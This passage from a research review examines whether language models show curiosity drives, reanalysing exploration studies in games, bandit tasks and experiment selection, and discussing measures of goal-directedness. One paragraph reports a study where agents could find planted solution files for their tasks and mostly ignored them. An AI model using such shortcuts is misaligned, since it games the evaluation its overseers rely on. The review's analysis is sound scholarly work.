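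The results were less clear in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Uncertainty peaked at layer 7, the choice at layer 15 and empowerment at layer 22, so the choice no longer appeared before uncertainty. Setting the uncertainty feature to zero greatly reduced the weight on uncertainty and the number of elements found. Setting the empowerment feature to zero barely changed the weights and only slightly reduced performance.

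Removing the uncertainty feature damaged much more of the model's play than its preference for rarely used elements. This makes the result weaker evidence that the feature caused the preference than if the rest of the model's play had stayed intact. Pan and colleagues suggest that the feature helps the model process the task's context and history. A language model that can no longer interpret the record of past attempts will lose any preference that depends on that record, whether the preference comes from a drive or from imitation.

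The empowerment feature shows that a network can represent a property without favoring it in its choices. Llama's activity contained information related to which elements are useful, yet most of the models had almost no preference for useful elements. That information could come from learning what people can make with clay, even in a language model with no tendency to choose useful elements.

### Does o1 have a drive for empowerment?

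o1's weight on empowerment was higher than people's, which makes it the obvious candidate among the five language models for having a drive, but the weight has several other possible explanations.

The first is that o1 was following instructions. Pan and colleagues asked the models to discover new elements, and useful elements lead to more discoveries. A capable language model with no interest in the game would favour empowering pairs just to do what the prompt asked. An earlier experiment, *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), has the same limitation, because its open-ended version also asked its models to discover as many items as possible.

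The human results show that the weight reveals little about motive. Unpaid players of Little Alchemy 2 had a weight of 0.38, and players who earned money for each element in Tiny Alchemy had a similar one, 0.30. The evidence that the unpaid players explored for the sake of exploring is that they chose to play and kept playing. There is no comparable evidence for o1, which made 500 attempts because the experiment required them.

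The chance that a pair works could also explain a player's choices, but the regression that Pan and colleagues describe has no separate score for it, only for empowerment and uncertainty. Brändle and colleagues' extra analyses suggest that this omission matters a great deal. It may matter even more for language models, because the game had over ten million downloads by 2021 and its recipes have probably appeared in training text. A language model that had memorized some recipes would choose many working pairs, and this would look like a preference for empowerment in the regression.

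Pan and colleagues also changed the empowerment score, which made it more like a record of rewards. They started with the values from Brändle and colleagues' network, then raised the scores of the two elements in an attempt when it produced something new and lowered them slightly when it failed. In an invented example where each success multiplies an element's score by 1.1 and each failure by 0.9, an element that starts at 10 would rise to 13.3 after three successes or fall to 7.3 after three failures. A player who simply returned to elements that had worked before would then appear to be seeking empowerment.

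Such updates are defensible because a few successes may indicate that an element combines well with others. But each success also leaves one fewer discovery to make with that element. If a player uses "human" to make one of its 83 products, only 82 remain. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same empowerment model in simulated players, but sets a pair's empowerment to zero once a player has tried it, whether or not it worked. A regression with this version of the score might give o1 a different weight.

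Imitation of human text is another possible explanation, because the empowerment score also depends on patterns in such text. The score starts from word vectors learned from Wikipedia, and it is high when those vectors suggest that two things combine into something useful. A base model has learned from similar text, so if asked to continue a list of attempts, it would probably assign a higher probability to "life + clay" than to "glass + alien", partly because myths and religious texts describe people made from clay. Its probabilities could therefore correlate substantially with the empowerment scores even if nothing in the model sought control over future options. The four-box menu avoids some of the overlap between empowerment and imitation by stating what each box contains, so the experimenter can calculate empowerment without estimating it from word meanings.

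Finally, o1's weight may be higher than people's because o1 chose less randomly, which would raise its weights on both empowerment and uncertainty. The ratio between the two weights would be a fairer way to compare what people and o1 preferred.

The other language models' low weights are just as uncertain, because the regression used a network's approximation of human expectations instead of the language models' own. Llama could have been seeking empowerment while misjudging which elements are useful, which would also fit its low scores.

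### What a reanalysis would add

Pan and colleagues did not fit an imitation predictor, so it isn't known how much of any preference for empowerment would remain after accounting for human text. Fitting one to the existing choices could largely answer this, without another game.

The Llama models are the best place to start, because Meta has published the base model of each. The experimenter would give the base model the same transcript as the post-trained version and calculate the probability it assigns to the pair that the post-trained version chose. An inventory of 35 elements allows 630 pairs, and all but the 35 pairs of an element with itself can be written in two orders. The base model may assign a higher probability to one order for reasons of style, so the experimenter should add the probabilities of both. Scoring every pair on every trial would take a lot of computation, but comparing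 the chosen pair with a random sample of alternatives, as Brändle and colleagues did, would be enough to estimate the weights.

OpenAI has not released a base model for o1, so predicting o1's choices would require a base model from another developer. A second kind of predictor could be trained on human players' nearly 4.7 million attempts, which are enough data to model what people try next, given their inventory and history.

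The new regression should include at least these scores:

- the log of the imitation predictor's probability
- the estimated chance that the pair works
- empowerment without the adjustments for success and failure
- recent success with each element, as a separate score
- how often and how recently the player has used each element

Recency should have its own term because it had by far the largest weight in Brändle and colleagues' data, 1.76. Part of that weight came from the game's design, which left elements from failed combinations in the play area, but it was still 0.68 in Tiny Alchemy, which had no such area. Language models also tend to repeat themselves, and the traditional ones in Pan and colleagues' experiment often retried combinations that had already failed.

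If o1's weight on empowerment fell to zero once the regression included the chance of success, the best explanation would be that o1 was good at finding working pairs. If the weight fell only when the regression included the imitation predictor, o1's preference would be no stronger than expected from human text or human play. For the Llama models, a weight near zero might become negative, which would mean that they chose useful elements less often than their base models predicted.

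A weight that persisted after all these additions would be a more interesting finding than the current one, but it could still come from the instruction to discover elements. Reanalysis can't rule out that explanation, because every model's prompt set the same goal. Ruling it out would require new games in which the prompt sets no goal, or rewards something that empowering elements don't help with. Newer language models can already play. Colas and colleagues, for example, used agents running on Gemini 3.0 Flash in a group version of the game to test whether rules for sharing discoveries also work for other kinds of player. Repeating the solo game with current models would also show whether o1's high weight was peculiar to that 2024 model.

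## Uncertainty and learning progress in other tasks

Little Alchemy 2 is poorly suited to testing for uncertainty seeking because choices guided by its uncertainty score are hard to tell apart from random ones. Slot-machine games and tasks in which a player chooses laboratory experiments are better, since a researcher can work out how much the player still has to learn about each option. Testing for learning progress requires a task in which a player can master something and then decide whether to move on.

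### Learning progress in a potion game

Psychologists have fitted learning-progress models to people's choices with some success. Ten and colleagues let participants choose freely among four guessing games, then compared models that scored each game on the player's success rate, on learning progress, or on both. Models that included learning progress fitted best. Participants also used their success rate to avoid games that were too easy.

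*Latent learning progress drives autonomous goal selection in human reinforcement learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) considered progress that doesn't yet show in the results. Its participants, the 175 people from the potion game, picked one of six potions and then looked for its recipe by trial and error. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes. After six different failures, the next untried recipe has a 1 in 6 chance of working instead of 1 in 12, so the player has made progress even though the success rate is still zero. The study found that this hidden progress influenced which potions people chose, more for some people than for others.

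Molinaro and colleagues later turned the potion game into text and had five language models play it 50 times each. Each player first practised every potion, then made 144 free choices of what to brew, and finally took a surprise test on the recipes. The human participants got no extra payment or course credit for learning any recipe, so most of their effort to learn was probably intrinsically motivated.

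| Player | Goal entropy | Chose the same potion again | Favourite's place on the list (0 = top) | Success while learning | Success in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 2.1 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 1.7 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 1.2 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 3.6 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 2.4 | 87% | 22% |
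| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 0.0 | 7% | 16% |

Goal entropy measures how widely a player spreads its choices. It is 0 for a player who always picks one potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. The human average corresponds to an even spread over about five potions, and GPT-5's average corresponds to little more than one.

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept brewing it, which explains its high score while learning and its low score in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck just as consistently to the potion at the top of the list, but in a typical run it never managed to brew that potion. A player who avoids recipes that have already failed will find any potion within 24 attempts, so Claude must have been repeating failed recipes.

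Learning progress explains neither pattern. GPT-5's success rate could not improve once it knew the recipe, and Claude's never improved. When progress is zero for every potion, the formula predicts a random choice among the six, which would repeat the previous potion 17 per cent of the time, far below the observed 93 per cent. A tendency to repeat choices, with a position bias for Claude, would fit much better.

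GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment. When Molinaro and colleagues asked it to think step by step, the rate at which it repeated its previous goal rose to 98 per cent. Claude's success rate improved to 45 per cent when acrobatic moves replaced the potions, but it still repeated its previous goal 96 per cent of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model whose choices look as if learning progress might predict them. It learned all six recipes and kept switching potions about as often as people did. But both Gemini and the human participants also cycled through potions they had already mastered, as if rehearsing, which a formula based on recent improvement doesn't predict. A player who expects a test has a reason to rehearse whether or not they enjoy learning.

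Molinaro and colleagues compared summary measures like those in the table but did not fit a learning-progress model to the language models' choices. The records contain the result of every attempt, so such a model could be fitted. Gemini's runs would be the most useful, since GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 changed goals too rarely to show why they changed.

The results also show that a language model can behave very differently from people without being curious. Every model's runs differed more from the most similar person than people differed from one another. A predictor built from these 175 people would therefore do badly on GPT-5, and almost any formula with a term for repetition would beat it. Beating a human-based predictor is evidence for curiosity only if the curiosity term is responsible for the improvement.

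### Uncertainty in slot-machine games

*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same choice models to the choices of people and language models playing slot machines for points. One game had two machines with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. The other had four machines whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. The human data came from earlier experiments with 45 and 31 people.

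Their fullest softmax model scores each machine as follows:

score = expected payoff + φ × uncertainty + ρ × (1 if the player chose this machine last time, otherwise 0)

A positive φ means the player favours uncertain machines, which psychologists call directed exploration. A softmax weight, β, then multiplies the whole score, and a low β counts as random exploration.

The uncertainty term is the standard deviation of an ideal observer's belief about a machine's average payoff, which makes it a better substitute for information gain than a count of past choices. In the two-machine game, an untried machine has an uncertainty of 10 points, and pulling it once would yield 1.73 bits about its average. After that pull, the uncertainty is 3.0 points and a second pull would yield 0.47 bits. Uncertainty and information gain rank the machines in the same order as long as the machines are equally noisy,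 which they were in these games. With equal noise, a positive φ is consistent with a player seeking either surprise or information gain.

For people in the four-machine game, β was about 0.17, φ about 0.9 and ρ about 5.4. One extra point of uncertainty therefore made up for about 0.9 points of expected payoff, and staying with the same machine was worth about 5.4 points. If two machines were otherwise equal, a player with these values would choose the one they had just played about 71 per cent of the time.

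In the two-machine game, the uncertainty term mattered for some language models and not for others. The table shows the average log-likelihood per choice for players that the fitting procedure had held out:

| Player | Payoff only | Payoff and uncertainty | Payoff, uncertainty and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.393 | −0.346 | −0.335 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.385 | −0.381 | −0.381 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.322 | −0.319 | −0.319 |
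| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | −0.413 | −0.334 | −0.324 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | −0.357 | −0.287 | −0.229 |

Adding uncertainty barely improved the predictions for GPT-4o-mini or for DeepSeek-V3 when it answered immediately. It greatly improved them for o3-mini and for DeepSeek-V3 when it could reason in writing first. Zhang and colleagues estimated a positive φ in both of these cases, higher than the human estimate, which suggests that the models sought uncertainty. The better fit alone wouldn't show this, because adding uncertainty can also improve predictions for a player that avoids it.

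The models did worse in the four-machine game. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had negative values of φ even when they wrote out their reasoning, and models with built-in reasoning also fell well short of people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models fail at directed exploration in changing environments.

Their own check on the method makes this conclusion doubtful. They fitted the formula to the choices of an algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound, which by design adds an uncertainty bonus to each option. Its fitted φ was 1.4 in the two-machine game but −10 in the four-machine game, so a negative φ in that game can't show that a player avoids uncertainty.

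The likely cause is that the algorithm treats each machine's average as fixed, while the fitted formula assumes that the averages drift. In the algorithm, uncertainty about a machine stays low once it has been tried often enough. In the formula, uncertainty grows the longer a machine goes untried. The language models may also have treated the averages as fixed, because their prompt described "uncertain rewards over time" without mentioning that the averages change. φ is also the ratio of uncertainty's effect to payoff's effect, so it can become very large when payoff has little influence on the choices.

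The estimates of random exploration need similar care. Zhang and colleagues tested the non-reasoning models at low, default and high sampling temperatures, and the fitted parameters barely changed. If a low β mainly reflected random sampling, temperature should have changed it. Much of the apparent randomness may have come from consistent tendencies that the formula does not include.

Two features of the prompt would make even a clearly positive φ hard to interpret. The players' goal was to earn as many points as possible, and trying an uncertain machine is a sensible way to do that. The prompt also told each language model that it was "a real human agent". When reasoning brought the models closer to people in the two-machine game, it may have made them better at earning points or at imitating a human.

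Zhang and colleagues compared the language models with people but did not use human choices to predict the models' choices. Centaur would have been an obvious candidate because its training data included similar tasks.

### Uncertainty in the choice of experiments

The most recent of these studies, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gave language models a realistic reason to explore. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) chose experiments from seven datasets of published results. One dataset covered a chemical reaction with 1,728 possible combinations of ingredients, temperature and concentration. The model had to find combinations with a high yield. It picked five combinations in each of ten rounds and saw their results before picking the next five.

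Akke and colleagues then fitted a softmax rule with two weights:

P(experiment) is proportional to exp(V × predicted result + U × uncertainty)

Both scores came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untested combinations from those of similar tested ones and estimates how far off each prediction might be. Each experiment the language model chose was compared with 64 random ones it had not chosen.

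The language models strongly favoured experiments with good predicted results and strongly avoided uncertain ones. When they reasoned before choosing and had the full chemical descriptions, the weight on uncertainty, U, was between −3.2 and −2.7. If two experiments have the same predicted result but one is one standard deviation more uncertain, a weight of −3 gives the more uncertain one about one-twentieth the odds of being chosen. Even a statistical method that always picked the best predicted result avoided uncertainty less than the models did.

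The language models' negative U doesn't seem to depend on their knowledge of chemistry. That knowledge, which the Gaussian process lacked, could make an experiment look hopeless rather than uncertain. But U was still between −2.9 and −2.6 when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemistry with arbitrary categories, such as cars and trees. The ranking of the players on this weight also held when they changed the settings of the Gaussian process.

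The same models kept discussing exploration in their written reasoning, and a second language model, acting as judge, found it in 92 per cent of the reasoning traces. The models usually acted on these ideas too, in that 94 per cent of their exploratory hypotheses mentioned at least one ingredient or setting that they went on to select. Yet a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with experiments that were more unusual or further from those already done.

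Akke and colleagues call the cause "context-stickiness", meaning that the models build their proposals around the experiments listed in the prompt. To test this, they first gave the models a statistical tool that could rank experiments by predicted result, uncertainty or a mix of the two. They then removed the list of past experiments, so the models could learn from the data only through the tool.

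In the version without chemistry, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a U of about −1.8 with both the tool and the list. Removing the list and the tool's options for filtering candidates raised U by 0.5 to 1.4. Removing only the list had almost the same effect, so the filters were not the main cause. Across all five models, removing the list brought the agents to about the level of Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores using random draws from a posterior distribution.

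The recovery was only partial, as GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 still chose experiments closer to earlier ones than random picks would have been. Akke and colleagues could not establish whether the change helped or harmed the search for good results. Some of the increase may also be due to the tool, because an agent that can't see the past experiments has little to guide it except the tool's suggestions. Akke and colleagues reply that the agents' stated intentions also matched their actual exploration more closely without the list. This is some evidence that the agents' own behaviour changed, although an agent that wanted to explore could also have done so by choosing a more exploratory setting on the tool.

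### Weak exploration and weak preference

Akke and colleagues conclude that the language models lack the competence to explore, not the wish to. This distinction matters for any fitted curiosity weight, because a chooser whose actions reveal little new information may still value such information highly but be bad at recognising where to find it.

Misjudging uncertainty would not by itself produce weights like those in the chemistry experiments, though. If a language model sought uncertain experiments but could not identify them, its choices would be unrelated to the real uncertainty and U would be near zero. A value of −3 requires something that systematically pulls choices towards familiar options. Staying close to the examples in the prompt would do this, even without an aversion to uncertainty. One of Akke and colleagues' comparison methods changes a single component of the best experiment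 so far, and it also ends up choosing familiar options although it never calculates uncertainty.

They argue for a lack of competence based on three observations: the models wrote about exploring, an added instruction to consider uncertainty made little difference, and help with the statistics made a larger difference.

The written reasoning is the weakest part of this case. Scientists often write about exploring, and the prompt asked for hypotheses that would "maximize discovery potential", so a model with no preference for information could have produced the same text. The changes to the tool and the list are better evidence, because they altered the behaviour of the same models. They suggest the weak exploration did not come from a fixed preference for the familiar, but they don't show a preference for information for its own sake, since exploring was a means of finding high yields.

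Like a model's written reasoning, its answers to a questionnaire can differ from its behaviour. In a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wang and colleagues gave language models a human curiosity questionnaire along with tests of behaviour. The models expressed a stronger desire for knowledge than people do, but tended to choose cautiously when outcomes were uncertain.

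In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) illustrate a more basic failure in coding and office tasks. They put the complete solution to a task where the agent was likely to come across it, for instance in a file called "solution.sh". They ran gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on three sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
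|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Engländer and colleagues call this a lack of "environmental curiosity". But the solution would have helped with the assigned task, so even an agent with no curiosity had a reason to look at it. Ignoring it is therefore better evidence of what the agents notice than of what they value.

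Further tests support this interpretation. When prompted to reflect on what it had just seen, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 53 per cent of runs, up from 37 per cent. When instructed to run the file, it did so in 95 per cent of runs. More reasoning effort also helped. A language model that judged the written reasoning found no run in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 suspected a trap. Where the agents ignored a solution, they stated a preference for working independently in at most 5 per cent of runs. An agent might still have avoided the file because its training discouraged cheating, without writing that down.

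Results like these also go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games in which the player has to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The weak exploration of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4 therefore does not show that the newest models explore poorly. Their high scores are not evidence of curiosity, though, because even a player who only wants to win has to find out how a game works.

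### What researchers have fitted so far

Some studies measure curiosity-related quantities without fitting a model of choice. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, let adults and children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal. They also trained reinforcement learning agents on the game, but none was a language model.

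Lidayan and colleagues scored each player on entropy (here, the variety of situations the player had been in), information gain and empowerment (how much control the player had). People who achieved more in the game tended to have higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. They suggest that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment a better one later.

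These correlations are weak evidence of what the players were seeking. A player's inventory was part of the definition of a situation, so collecting new materials and making new tools could raise entropy and the achievement score together. The empowerment score added up the control a player had experienced across all situations, so it also tended to be higher for people who got further in the game. The measure of information gain was based on how often a player had tried each action in each situation, so trying many useless actions could raise it. To find out whether any of these quantities guided the players, one would have to compare the actions they took with the ones they passed up.

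Only some of the four theories of curiosity have had that kind of test with language models. For the studies of Little Alchemy 2, potions, slot machines and laboratory experiments, the position is as follows:

| Quantity | Fitted to language models' choices? |
|---|---|
| Surprise | Not as a separate score |
| Information gain | Only through stand-ins: how seldom the player had used an element, or the uncertainty of a prediction |
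| Learning progress | No, although psychologists have fitted it to people |
| Empowerment | Yes, by Pan and colleagues in Little Alchemy 2 |

Pan and colleagues' count of past uses is the crudest of these stand-ins for information gain. The slot-machine score is close to the actual information gain if the player's beliefs are right. The score for laboratory experiments measures the uncertainty about a single experiment, but an experiment can also reveal something about similar ones, so the most uncertain choice isn't always the most informative.

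None of these studies included an imitation predictor. Zhang and colleagues compared language models with people, Akke and colleagues compared them with statistical methods, and Molinaro and colleagues used Centaur as another player rather than to predict the others. The fits therefore can't show whether a language model's tendency to seek or avoid uncertainty is its own or was picked up from human text. Akke and colleagues have published their prompts, reasoning traces and outputs, so other researchers could add a base model's predictions to their comparison without repeating the experiments.

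## Whether a better fit is evidence of a drive

Suppose a study did compare a curiosity model with an imitation predictor, and the curiosity model predicted a language model's choices better. The argument that this is evidence of a drive starts from how people ordinarily talk. They say that a cat wants to go out, or that a chess program wants to trade queens, because this helps them predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent and predict its behavior from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which predicts a thing's behavior from its mechanics.

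### Turning fit into odds

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's distinction into a calculation. In their terms, a device maps what it has observed directly to what it does next, while an agent has a goal and picks actions that serve it. Both descriptions can apply to the same system, so the calculation compares how well they predict its behaviour. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

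P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and usually takes the best step. As a device, it reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it. Here are the log-likelihoods for several paths, where the number closer to zero marks the better description:

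| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| Random moves | −141.6 | −144.1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another (agent must keep one goal) | −64.5 | −92.1 |
| The same path (agent may change goals) | −64.5 | −30.3 |

The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle on the straight path is an agent. They are about 12 to 1 that the triangle making random moves is a device, although neither description predicts such moves well. A simple reaction predicts the moves of the triangle that turns at each wall far better than any of the four goals does. An observer might still say that this triangle wants to avoid walls, which was not one of the four goals. The last two rows describe a single path, which looks like a device's if agents have to keep one goal but like an agent's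 if they may change it.

BIC gives a rough version of this calculation for the boxes. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, the odds between them are about e raised to half the difference in their BICs. The strength of the evidence for a drive always depends on which rival models the experimenter tested. For the 100 choices fitted earlier, the information-gain model had a BIC of 263.1 and random choice had 277.3, so the odds are about 1,200 to 1 in favour of curiosity. Imitation had a BIC of 259.2, so the odds are about 7 to 1 against curiosity when imitation is the rival. If all three models were equally plausible beforehand, the information-gain model would have a probability of about 12 per cent.

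The odds also depend on how heavily complexity counts against a model. In an idealised version of their method, Orseau and colleagues halve a device's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A base model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take 16 billion bits to describe, while its advantage over information gain on these 100 choices is less than three bits, so curiosity would win easily. BIC favours the base model because it doesn't count that model's parameters. BIC seems fairer here, since the experimenter already has the base model and knows that the subject started as something similar. Orseau and colleagues also allow for priors that reflect what the observer already knows.

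A system doesn't have to plan ahead to count as an agent on this approach. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network in the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves from the current position, which plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. A language model that opens informative boxes might justify a similar description, but "it continues the text as a curious person would" is just as short.

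### Measuring goal-directedness

Odds grow with the number of choices, so they don't show how strong a tendency is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that does, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single choice it amounts to this:

goal-directedness = average log-probability under the best-fitting softmax rule − average log-probability under random choice

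In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best softmax rule also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random choice has an average of −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

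For the subject that opened A 45 times in 100, the measure gives 0.094 for information gain, out of a maximum of 1.386 with four boxes. Doubling every score would not change this value, because the best weight would halve. The measure can therefore be used to compare quantities on different scales, such as information gain and empowerment.

The comparison with random choice is the weak point. A subject that copied the base model would open A 40 per cent of the time and score 0.054 for information gain, more than half the real subject's score, without any curiosity of its own. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure as how much evidence there is for a goal-directed chooser over a random one, but for a language model, random choice isn't the most important alternative.

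The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. The subject opened D only 20 times, less often than chance, yet its goal-directedness towards empowerment is 0.007 rather than negative. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest a signed version. The experimenter should check the sign of the fitted weight.

They also prove that if an action can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the chooser will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. Suppose opening a box could earn points later, but only through what the chooser learned from it. A chooser that cared only about points would look at least as interested in what it learned as in the points. The measure therefore can't show that a chooser seeks something for its own sake, so it can't establish a drive in the sense defined here.

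Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to attempts to measure goals objectively. One of their counterexamples replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Left and right now have the same score, so the softmax rule gives each a probability of 0.5 at any weight. This is no better than random choice, so the measure is zero whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole or is just wandering about.

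MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect, which seems to deal with this case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the answer depends on how someone models the situation. If entering the hole from the left and entering it from the right count as different outcomes, the mouse does affect the outcome. A mouse that always went left could then score 0.69 for a supposed goal of entering from the left, although its behaviour wouldn't have changed.

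The same problem can arise with the boxes. If all four held coins like A's, even a strongly curious chooser would open each a quarter of the time and score zero. This is a serious objection to treating the measure as an amount of wanting, but a weaker objection to treating it as evidence of wanting. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean there is no goal.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. In the menu, A is the only box with anything to learn, the only box with a coin of unknown bias and the box with the most earlier openings. A score of 1 for A and 0 for the rest could describe a taste for any of these, so each taste gets exactly 0.094. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property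 of the system itself. They are right about a single menu, but the three tastes would predict different choices across more varied menus, so the experimenter could at least rule some of them out.

A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from willingness by comparing a model's result with the best it could achieve using skills it has shown elsewhere:

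goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of each block's height. If random choice gives 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill should allow 17, and it builds 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, especially on gathering information. They took fewer measurements for the tower than when their only task was to estimate a height. A model may therefore fail to seek information it is able to get. But Everitt and colleagues assigned the goal, so the score measures how fully a model pursues a given task, not whether it wants information for its own sake.

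### When successful prediction is enough

All this assumes that a desire is separate from the behaviour it explains, which interpretationists deny. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes their view as holding that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, it would be a mistake to look for a further fact behind the successful explanation.

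Lederman and Mahowald stress that this view allows very simple creatures to have desires and does not require consciousness or intelligence. Cook, Modig and colleagues set a stricter condition in *What Do LLMs Want?*. They study the preferences that shape language models' economic decisions, but write that the models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient". An interpretationist would accept that language models aren't sentient and still ask whether attributing wants to them explains what they do.

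Interpretationism gives less support to a curiosity model than it may seem to, because a good explanation has to cover more than one kind of choice. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that a very good fit to one kind of choice did not carry over to another. They had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices, which is an excellent fit by the standard of most psychological models.

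Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The table shows how often they preferred the entry written under the first condition, ignoring ties:

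| Comparison | First entry preferred |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. The other comparisons show that the models could vary the quality of their work and the judges could tell. The harmful outcomes also show that the models didn't ignore the sponsor's promise.

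*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the study with replies to readers, proposes assuming that models have no desires until there is evidence that they do. It also records two objections. One reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The summary replies that the models seldom expressed this suspicion in their written reasoning, and that the harmful outcomes had an effect in the same kind of prompt. Another reader asked about people in similar situations, but the study has no data on them.

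Without a human comparison, the result is weak evidence that the models have no desires, because a professional translator might do equally good work whichever charity stood to gain and still care which one did. It is much stronger evidence against inferring a desire from a fitted utility. A curiosity weight fitted only to choices among boxes could likewise predict new choices of the same kind and nothing else.

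Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to views of this kind in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They argue that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it belongs to that perspective and not to the system. They also argue that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because the behaviour then defines the agency it was supposed to indicate. Interpretationists can accept much of this, since they think having a desire consists in behaving in ways that the desire explains well. But a good fit doesn't establish the internal cause that a drive requires.

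### Curiosity as a kind of computation

Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring a shared mechanism from matched performance the "ascription fallacy". An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but a theory of flapping doesn't explain the aeroplane. Their 2026 critique applies this to Centaur, whose training rewarded agreement with human choices and so made agreement likely whatever the mechanism. They propose judging a model on its performance, how closely its structure matches that of the natural system, and how many tasks it covers.

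The same argument applies to any curiosity formula that fits a language model. According to *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states. In the box example, the fitted weight of 1.7 assumes that the subject expects 0.531 bits from A. If the subject wrongly believes that A's coin always lands the same way up, it expects a full bit from one toss, and a weight of 0.9 predicts the same choices. The choices alone can't show whether the subject has a strong interest in a little information, a weaker interest in more information, or a liking for the word "unknown".

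For Amayuelas and colleagues, curiosity is a kind of computation, so behaviour is at best indirect evidence of it. They set out five conditions for a curious agent:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during an episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once.
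5. In open-ended settings, it chooses what to investigate.

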